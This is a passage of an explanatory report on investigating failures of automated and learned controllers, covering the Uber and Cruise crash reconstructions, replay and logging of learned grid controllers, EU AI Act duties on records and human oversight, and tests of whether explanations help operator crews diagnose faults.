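| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
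| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its usual goal, such as following a lane, and its earlier positions. It never predicted that the woman would cross the road. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position is not enough to calculate a speed, so the software usually treated her as stationary. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle would.

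The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

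Investigators could follow all this because the software had logged its classifications and predictions as well as its commands. The steering and braking records alone would have shown only that the car drove on and barely slowed. Uber also played back the sensor data for the investigators, who checked the car's recorded motion against data from separate modules that Volvo had built into it. Those modules had kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact.

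The timeline does not show why the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". Classifiers of this kind are usually neural networks, but the NTSB describes only this one's outputs, not how it worked. The NTSB attributed the failure to recognise a pedestrian to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Finding a remedy did not require explaining each label, because the rule that discarded earlier positions made any change of label dangerous. Uber changed that rule after the crash.

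### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent had reviewed the car's recorded perceptions, predictions and plans frame by frame.

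A deep-learning model in the self-driving car predicted the paths of everyone nearby. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility because it compared each path only with the self-driving car's planned route.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the report's separate timelines and criticised the Cruise car's earlier decision to speed up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but the extra speed left the car less time to react when she was thrown back into its path.

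The dragging had a different cause. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to a recall notice on the website of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car's response depended partly on where the impact was. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. Investigators would have learned little about either mistake from an explanation of the neural network's predictions.

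Cruise's staff took hours to learn what the car had recorded. A 14-second video reached the company within minutes, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had processed the rest of the car's data. At 3:45, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but not exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen.

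The investigation also relied heavily on Cruise. Exponent used data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that it was complete. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman, who had only the published reports, advises readers to assume that these present Cruise as favourably as possible.

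### What an exact replay needs

In a replay, investigators feed the recorded inputs to a stored copy of the controller. If the copy doesn't reproduce the logged actions, the record is incomplete or the replay setup differs from the original.

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the controller received them | The archive may contain a corrected reading that arrived after the decision |
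| Model version and settings | A retrained network may choose another action |
| Internal memory | The same reading can lead to different decisions, depending on what came before |
| Random seeds | A policy that draws its actions at random may draw a different one |
| Software and hardware details | Small rounding differences may tip a close decision |
| Times from synchronised clocks | Investigators may put readings and actions in the wrong order |

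Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different scores for an action. This rarely changes which action the controller chooses, but a single different switching action can change the state of the grid for every later decision.

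NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version in Uber's car. Koopman found no mention in the Cruise reports of a methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or communication logs, beyond downloading data from the car. Even with a perfect copy of a controller, investigators can't replay its decisions without its inputs, and some generators in the 2025 Iberian blackout had no fault records.

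### How much storage this takes

Suppose a grid controller reads 1,000 measurements at 4 bytes each, or 4 kilobytes per decision. If it decides every five minutes, it makes 105,120 decisions a year, and its inputs take up

105,120 × 4 kB ≈ 420 MB.

That fits on a cheap memory stick. At a hundred decisions a second, the rate of the fastest radio network applications, a year of inputs takes up

100 × 31,536,000 × 4 kB ≈ 12.6 TB.

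Even this much data would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and an operator that kept only the last 30 days would need about 1 TB. Each version of a network with a million parameters takes up 4 MB, so saving a new version every day would add about 1.5 GB a year. If the controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, engineers also have to save those changes, and these can take far more space than the inputs.

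Vehicle recorders often keep only a short period around a crash, partly because cameras and lidar produce much more data than most grid controllers do. A grid recording that short could miss the cause of a failure. In the Iberian blackout, it would have missed the steps operators took earlier to counter the oscillations. Storage costs don't justify such short records for most grid controllers.

### Counterfactual replay

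A counterfactual replay changes one thing, such as an input or a rule, and runs the event again. Uber did this for the NTSB by running the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the newer software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But that version contained many changes, so the test doesn't show which of them would have helped.

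Investigators can learn more by changing rules one at a time. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the original software had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, at up to its normal limit of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39 mph. The reduction is small because another rule prevented braking from increasing faster than 5 m/s³. With immediate braking and the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. An investigator who studied only the one-second delay would have missed most of this reduction.

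Recorded sensor data become unreliable for testing a changed controller once it acts differently from the original. If Uber's car had braked 4 seconds earlier, its sensors would have viewed the road from other positions, and the woman might have walked differently. From that point, a simulation has to replace the recording. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, would have handled 20 variations of her movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, whatever the car did.

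Cruise told NHTSA that with its updated software the car would have remained stationary after the collision. This claim is easier to test because an investigator needs to know only whether the new software would keep the car stationary, and the recorded data are valid up to that decision.

Exponent's conclusions about the first impact are harder to reconcile. It calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Yet it also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened 2.9 seconds before impact. By Exponent's figures, the car would then have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking in time.

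On a grid, other controllers would also respond to the change. In the earlier example, two voltage controllers each corrected by 1.2 times their error, which made an initial error of 1 percent grow. An investigator might want to know what would have happened if the first controller had corrected by only 0.6 times its error.

| Replay | First voltage error after ten steps |
|---|---|
| What happened | 4.4% |
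| First controller changed, second repeats its recorded actions | 2.7% and still growing |
| First controller changed, second reacts to the new voltages | 0.02% |

The change would have prevented the accident, because the errors die away when the second controller can react to it. If the investigator instead replays that controller's recorded actions, the change seems only to reduce the problem, because those actions were responses to voltages that would no longer have occurred. A useful replay therefore needs a working copy of the second controller, even if it belongs to a company that doesn't want to share it.

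### What carries over to infrastructure

Logging intermediate results is useful for grids as well as cars, but a grid controller may not produce any that people can read. A neural network that turns line flows directly into a switching action has no intermediate result comparable to a car's label "bicycle". Its designers could make it forecast the line loadings before each action and log the forecast. If a line then overloaded unexpectedly, investigators could check whether the forecast had missed the overload or the controller had acted despite predicting it. They would still have to test whether the controller had used the forecast to choose its action.

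The delay at Cruise is also relevant to control rooms, where operators need to know quickly which records exist and whether a short extract leaves out part of the event. A recorder should also save what the operators' screens displayed, so that investigators don't have to rely on memory.

Other conditions in these crashes were unusually favourable for reconstruction. One company's software controlled each car, and cameras recorded the scene. The Tempe video clearly shows that the object was a woman with a bicycle, but no camera can show which substation layout would have been best. A grid disturbance may also involve dozens of owners, each with its own clocks and records. However, engineers can calculate power flows far more reliably than they can predict a pedestrian's next step, so a counterfactual replay of a grid disturbance could be more accurate than one of a crash if the owners shared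 their data.

### Whether learned controllers are harder to reconstruct

With complete records, a learned controller's actions may be easier to reconstruct than those of older automation. Engineers can rerun a stored network as often as they like, which is impossible with a relay whose settings nobody kept. GE's engineers had the code for FirstEnergy's alarm software but still had to recreate a coincidence of timing to find the fault. The learned controller's advantage comes from good records and has little to do with learning, so a company loses it if the next update overwrites the network's parameters.

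Rerunning the controller reproduces its decision but does not explain it. If the controller disconnected line 12 and does so again in the replay, investigators know that the record is reliable, but not what prompted the action. They can change the readings one at a time to see when the decision changes, but this has the same weaknesses as other post-hoc explanations. If a relay had disconnected the line, they could read the threshold that triggered it.

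Explaining why training produced this response is harder still. If engineers suspect that the network disconnects line 12 because its training included too few double outages, they could test this by training ten networks on the original data and ten on data with more double outages. If nine of the first ten make the mistake and only one of the second ten does, the suspicion is probably right. But this may take weeks of computing, and engineers can do it only if someone kept the training data, reward function and simulator as well as the accident log.

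Operators who have to decide whether to switch the controller back on may not be able to wait for that. They may find it more useful to know when else the controller would make the same mistake. Engineers can start from the recorded state, vary the demand and the outages in a simulator, and map the conditions in which the controller still disconnects line 12. The map won't explain the mistake, but operators could use it to keep the controller switched off in those conditions.

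## Legal duties of transparency and human oversight

Investigators need stored inputs, model versions and settings, and whether they find them depends partly on what the law requires companies to keep. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act of 2024, which sets its strictest design and record-keeping requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, with fewer falling on deployers, the organisations that use it. A grid operator that trains its own controller is both a provider and a deployer.

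The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to act, but not automation that only follows rules people wrote. It would therefore cover a learned controller but not the relays and separation schemes on the same grid.

### When a controller is high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III of the Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components for managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, gas, water and heating supplies. A controller that runs part of a grid is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

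The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component can now qualify if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its malfunction would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

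Suppose a company sells a controller that reroutes power to reduce congestion costs. If one wrong switching action could cut off a hospital, the consequences of failure make the controller a safety component, even though its stated purpose is optimisation. Providers decide the stated purpose themselves, so the test based on consequences of failure matters most for controllers like this one.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems if they pose no significant risk of harm. An exempt system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) predicts that this exemption will matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than any of these tasks.

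### Grid, traffic and network controllers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk repeats on its help page *Critical Infrastructure*. They also limit the high-risk category in point 2 to systems used by organisations that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small utility.

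The table assumes that the user is such an organisation.

| System | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights itself | Yes | Commission's example |
| Analyses traffic but does not trigger changes | No | Commission's example |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or grid stability | Yes | Commission's example |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | Commission's example |
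| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Commission's example |
| Optimises a communication network or predicts its load | No | Commission's example |
| Switches high-voltage lines by itself | Probably | Failure test; no example |

Google's Green Light, which proposes traffic signal timings for engineers to approve, would probably fall outside these duties. Most applications that adjust open radio networks probably would too, although one might be covered if its failure blocked emergency calls.

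The guidelines' electricity examples are hard to reconcile. They include in Annex III software that detects anomalies and helps operators make decisions about grid stability, but exclude software that detects anomalies and warns of an outage, partly because it does not act by itself. Yet the guidelines also state that human involvement does not affect whether a use belongs in Annex III. A dispatcher's assistant that recommends switching actions resembles both examples, so its provider could argue for either classification.

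The provider of a controller that switches lines itself could point to the demand-forecasting example, which is not covered because separate equipment handles the core safety functions. That argument is weaker for switching because relays protect equipment, and may do so by disconnecting it, as happened to generators in Spain in 2025 while the voltage rose. Another difficulty is that a recital in the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as things the system does not need in order to function. Read literally, it would cover an emergency button but not the controller that runs the grid. However, recitals can't override the articles, and the failure test contains no such limit.

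The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the new definition became law. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify when the system presents a risk, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

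Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require a grid controller's logs to include raw inputs, internal memory or random seeds, and an exact replay may fail without them. A provider could log only switching actions and error messages and claim to have complied, though an authority could object that nobody can trace a bad decision without its inputs. Six months is also a short retention period. The final report on the Iberian blackout took almost eleven months, although investigators would normally secure the logs early. For a slow controller, storage costs do not justify recording less or deleting logs sooner.

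Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

The power-flow model LUMINA, for example, has inputs that leave out the lines' electrical properties. A provider who knew this would have to warn deployers that the model could fail on altered lines, and that warning would probably help them more than an explanation of any one prediction. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a system has no such ability, Article 13 does not clearly require the provider to add one,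 as long as deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

### Human oversight, clause by clause

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

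Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. In the earlier example of a voltage sensor that read too high, the control room could not see what the solar inverters were doing, so even a full understanding of the system would not have revealed the fault. Point (a) gives a regulator grounds to demand measurements of the inverters' behaviour, although it does not name specific signals.

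Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Dispatchers can learn about this bias in training, but those who rarely see a wrong recommendation may still stop checking.

Point (c) requires that they can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This is the closest the article comes to requiring explanations. It does not specify whether the tool is a SHAP ranking, a decision tree or a simulation of the proposed action, and it sets no standard for the tool's fidelity.

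Point (d) enables them to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A dispatcher can do this easily with a recommendation, but with a controller that acts every few seconds, the dispatcher can only reverse actions that have already affected the grid.

Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Freezing one of the two voltage controllers in the earlier example would have ended the growing swings. But stopping a controller on an overloaded grid may be dangerous, and a safe state there would need a fallback that keeps reducing the load on the lines.

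The fifth paragraph, which requires two people to verify a result, applies only to biometric identification.

None of these clauses sets a time limit. A provider could show that a trained operator can interpret the controller in 20 minutes, though an overheated power line may trip in 10. A court might well find that oversight which comes too late is not "effective", but the clauses don't specify how fast is fast enough, so the provider would have to decide.

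### Robustness, deployers and incident reports

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within itself or its environment, which providers can pursue through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. The Act does not specify a test for states outside the training data, so a provider may choose test conditions in which its controller does well.

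Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher may need that authority to stop a controller that saves the company money. Deployers must also monitor the system and ensure that input data under their control are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

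Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority once the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether most blackouts count as irreversible, because operators restore power within a day or so. Providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article.

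The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a learned controller, this should prevent a hurried retraining from overwriting the network that made the decision.

### No individual right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article expressly excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure.

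If a learned controller repeatedly cut off the same district during shortages, residents could not use Article 86 to ask why. The Act also exempts these systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out, so that duty would not require anyone to examine the pattern. Other laws might still help the residents.

The exclusion has little effect on diagnosis. The right belongs to people affected by a decision, who would use it afterwards, so it would not help a dispatcher during a disturbance. For dispatchers, the Act instead requires systems to be interpretable under Articles 13 and 14, which is a weaker duty than explaining each decision.

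### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

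The duties do not apply to systems already in use on that December date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city's traffic controller would therefore have a final deadline, but a private grid company's might never have one. The company would also have a reason to leave an old controller unchanged while the grid changed. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new data counts as a significant change in design.

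A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal. Providers who follow it can presume that they meet the duties it covers. The standards on logging, transparency and oversight are still drafts:

- For logging, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies, went out for comment in May 2026. An international draft on the same subject, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), reached that stage in November 2025, with publication planned for June 2027.
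- Transparency has its own part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which is not specific to any sector.
- For human oversight, the German standards body published a draft on 7 August 2026, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until 7 October.

If the international logging standard appears on schedule, providers will have less than six months to apply it before the duties begin. A grid company designing a recorder today has to guess what the standard will contain.

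### Must anyone examine interactions?

The two voltage controllers in the earlier example worked well alone but destabilised the grid together. Suppose both are learned and high-risk, and come from different companies.

The case that the Act covers them rests mainly on Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to "include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Article 15 requires systems to withstand errors, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. Providers' risk assessments must consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software, where applicable. On this reading, a company that sells voltage controllers for neighbouring substations must study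 the effect of another controller acting on the same voltage, because it can foresee that this will happen.

However, each of these duties binds a single provider and concerns only its own product. Monitoring under Article 72 starts only once the system is on the market, and the provider has no right to its competitor's model, settings or logs. Risk management covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, but the coupling between two substations is a property of the grid. Each provider could therefore test its controller alone and report in good faith that it is stable.

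The Omnibus strengthens cooperation in one situation, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then generally tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes. Providers must also make written agreements with suppliers of parts they build into their systems. Neither rule applies to two finished controllers that merely share a grid.

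Whether two controllers count as one AI system may depend on who configures them. The European Commission proposes to treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system with a combined high-risk purpose. If a grid company set up two controllers to regulate a district's voltage together, the pair might count as one system, and its provider would have to assess it as a whole. If two companies each installed a controller without consulting the other, there would probably be no provider responsible for assessing the pair.

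On balance, the Act requires each provider to consider interactions but doesn't require anyone to test the two systems together. A market surveillance authority could request both companies' logs after an accident and combine them, though no article requires it to look for interactions beforehand. Article 72 also mentions interactions only with other AI systems. If the other system were a conventional controller with a one-line rule, the provider would have to rely on the broader wording about robustness.

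### How North America reviews remedial action schemes

North American grid rules instead assign responsibility to someone with a model of the whole region. Standard PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in 2017, governs remedial action schemes. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* lists 552 of these schemes across the continent, including 282 in the western region.

The owner of a new scheme must submit its design to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has up to four months to review it. The scheme can't enter service until the coordinator's concerns are resolved. At least every five years, a planning coordinator must check that the scheme is still effective and still coordinates with others. Henneberg and Erwin recommend studies of how the scheme coordinates with other schemes, protection systems and control systems, and of what happens if one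 component fails or acts by accident.

Owners must also analyse every operation of a scheme, and every failure to operate when needed. They have to determine whether the right conditions triggered it, and whether it responded as designed, solved the problem and had any unintended effect. This analysis would have found that the El Centro scheme responded as designed in 2011 but that its effect was deficient. Under PRC-012-2, a deficiency leads to a corrective plan even if every component worked.

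Schemes with "limited impact" get a lighter review. A scheme qualifies only if neither its failure nor its accidental operation could contribute to a cascade or an uncontrolled separation. The San Onofre scheme should not have qualified, because its accidental operation could black out San Diego.

The 282 western schemes form 39,621 pairs, and planners can simulate only some of these pairs, in some grid states, during the review. The grid also adds solar plants every month, so it can change substantially in the five years between reviews.

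A learned controller might not count as a remedial action scheme, because the definition covers schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions, and a controller that responds to whatever it observes has no list of such conditions. Planners would still have to consider it as a control system when they reviewed the schemes around it. If the controller did count as a remedial action scheme, retraining it would probably be a change of logic that needed a new review. A company that retrained monthly would produce four versions during a four-month review and 60 in the five years between evaluations.

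European grid law has some relevant requirements beyond those in the AI Act. A 2017 EU regulation on running transmission systems requires operators to coordinate their special protection schemes with affected neighbours, though it was not written for learned controllers.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe arrangements. Operators are not legally required to follow this advice.

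The United States appears to have no binding federal rule specifically for learned grid controllers. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. That policy could include joint tests with neighbouring controllers, but a company would have to choose to include them and persuade neighbouring companies to take part.

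## What an explainability requirement would have to achieve

The AI Act sets no standard for how accurate or fast an explanation must be, so a company could plausibly claim to comply by showing dispatchers a ranking of influential inputs, even if the ranking had never helped anyone find a fault. If explanations are meant to restore operators' ability to diagnose failures, a requirement has to include a test of whether they do.

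### Six conditions

| Condition | Evidence that would count | What would only appear to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The signals are enough to identify the fault | Simulated runs with and without the fault never produce matching logs up to the deadline | A screen with hundreds of measurements |
| The explanation matches what the controller does | The action changes when testers alter a reading the explanation calls decisive, but not when they alter one it calls irrelevant | A fluent text, or shares that add up to the output |
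| The explanation covers interactions | It identifies the controllers involved when testers run several together and make them conflict | A correct explanation of each controller separately |
| It arrives within the time budget | Crews finish the diagnosis before the deadline | A program that computes the explanation in one second |
| It signals when the controller is out of its depth | The signal detects kinds of change that its developers did not prepare for, with few false alarms | High confidence, or success on changes the developers chose |
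| Trained operators reach the right diagnosis | Crews name the planted fault, and report none when there is none | Trust, satisfaction or agreement with the controller |

Developers who choose the test faults may pick ones their explanations handle well, even if they mean to be fair. An outside examiner should therefore keep some test faults secret from them. For example, if developers tuned a detector on outages of certain lines, the examiner should also test it on an outage of a different line.

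Respectable results on each condition can still add up to a poor overall result. Suppose the signals are enough to identify 95 percent of faults, the explanation is accurate for 90 percent of those, and crews then diagnose 90 percent in time. If diagnosis fails whenever any of these steps fails, crews will diagnose only

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77 percent

of faults. Only a test with crews measures this total. The separate tests help engineers find out why crews fail.

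### Ten minutes and twenty crews

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. The crew needs 2 minutes to detect the problem and 3 to carry out a remedy, which leaves 10 for diagnosis. Computing, reading and checking the explanation all use some of those 10 minutes. If the learned controller spends 4 minutes on its own remedies before it alerts the crew, only 6 remain.

Testers should count the crews that finish within 10 minutes rather than average the crews' times. If half the crews took 5 minutes and half took 13, the average would be 9 minutes, but half the crews would have run out of time.

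Suppose 20 crews try this in a simulator and all succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*²⁰, which equals 5 percent when

*p* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore supports a success rate of only 86 percent. Crews might still fail about one time in seven.

| Crews tested, all successful | Success rate supported at 95 percent confidence |
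|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If one of the 20 crews fails, the supported rate falls to 78 percent. Showing a 99 percent rate with one failure would take 473 crews instead of 299.

Few if any utilities have that many crews. A utility with six shift teams could test each team on 50 simulated faults, but the 300 results would not be independent, because a team that misunderstood the controller might repeat the same mistake. Several utilities could pool their results if their control rooms and training were similar enough. Even then, the success rate would apply only to faults like those in the simulator.

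### Criteria in aviation, the IEEE standard and nuclear power

In Issue 02 of its AI concept paper (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for operators from explanations for developers. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need to understand how a system reached a result so they can use it. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to understand the system's design in more depth.

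EASA wants explanations for operators to be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. An explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to judge whether a decision was appropriate, which comes close to requiring that operators be able to catch errors. EASA's paper suggests ways to demonstrate compliance for every attribute except validity, which the test of altering readings would help demonstrate.

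EASA also lets the amount of detail in an explanation depend on how much the user trusts the system, because a trusting user may accept less. This could give the least detail to operators who trust a controller too much, and they are the least likely to look for its mistakes.

Issue 02 is stronger on unfamiliar states. It calls for designers to monitor whether inputs stay within the declared range and distribution, and for users' training to include procedures for responding to the results. Al-Refai and colleagues note that the car safety standard ISO 21448 also emphasises detecting when a system has left its intended conditions and triggering a safe fallback. However, none of EASA's 19 explainability objectives specifically calls for an explanation of how two controllers affect each other.

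A newer version, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, the proposal keeps the distinction between operators and developers and allows an independent system to take over some of the oversight. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The agency suggested that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. Crew tests are one way to check this.

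IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, treats transparency as measurable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard that defines levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The 2021 edition is the most recent in IEEE's catalogue (IEEE, 2021).

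Separate levels let a buyer ask for a high level for investigators and a lower one for users, who may have no time to read anything. But a controller could reach a high level of transparency and still fail a crew test, because the level describes only the system, and a correct diagnosis also depends on the crew and the fault.

Nuclear regulators have been less specific. The Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles on AI, which they say are neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The principles cover how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*).

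A more recent exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together regulators, plant operators and technologists to consider an AI system that detects anomalies in a running plant. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants generally wanted as much explainability as possible, but considered it insufficient on its own for uses with higher safety consequences. For those, they emphasised several layers of defence, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model.

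### Safety without a diagnosis

Some engineers would go further and design systems so that safety doesn't depend on diagnosis at all. A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose the overload occurs once every two years and crews fail to handle it 14 percent of the time, a rate that a perfect result from 20 crews can't rule out. Crews would then fail about once in 14 years. If an automatic backup that needs no diagnosis failed once in 100 attempts, and its failures were independent of the crews', both would fail in the same overload about once in 1,400 years. Engineers could also run the backup through 299 simulated overloads far more easily than they could test 299 crews.

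After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, so operators no longer had to identify the accident before responding. They check whether the reactor is safely shut down, whether the coolant is close to boiling and whether the steam generators are removing heat, then act to restore whichever function is failing. A crew that sees the coolant boiling keeps injecting water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, as in 1979, or a broken pipe.

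Dispatchers could combine this approach with diagnosis. In the overload example, they could search for the cause until minute 10. If they had not found it by then, they would freeze the learned controller and reduce the flow on the line. The reduction would take three minutes, leaving two to spare.

A limit on a controller's authority can also contain a failure that nobody understands. In the earlier example, two neighbouring voltage controllers each corrected by 1.2 times its error, which made a shared error grow at every step. If a fixed rule limited each correction to 0.5 percent, the voltages would keep swinging, but after the first step they would stay less than half a percent from their target, far inside the permitted range of ±5 percent. An engineer could set this limit without foreseeing the interaction.

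Looser coupling can help in the same way. For example, the two controllers can take turns, or a line can have spare capacity that gives dispatchers longer to respond to an overload. In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey argues that owners should assume AI will fail and build infrastructure that limits the consequences and recovers quickly. Slides NASA published in 2021 show that EASA's approach already required developers to reduce the risk by other means if nobody could open the "AI black box" far enough.

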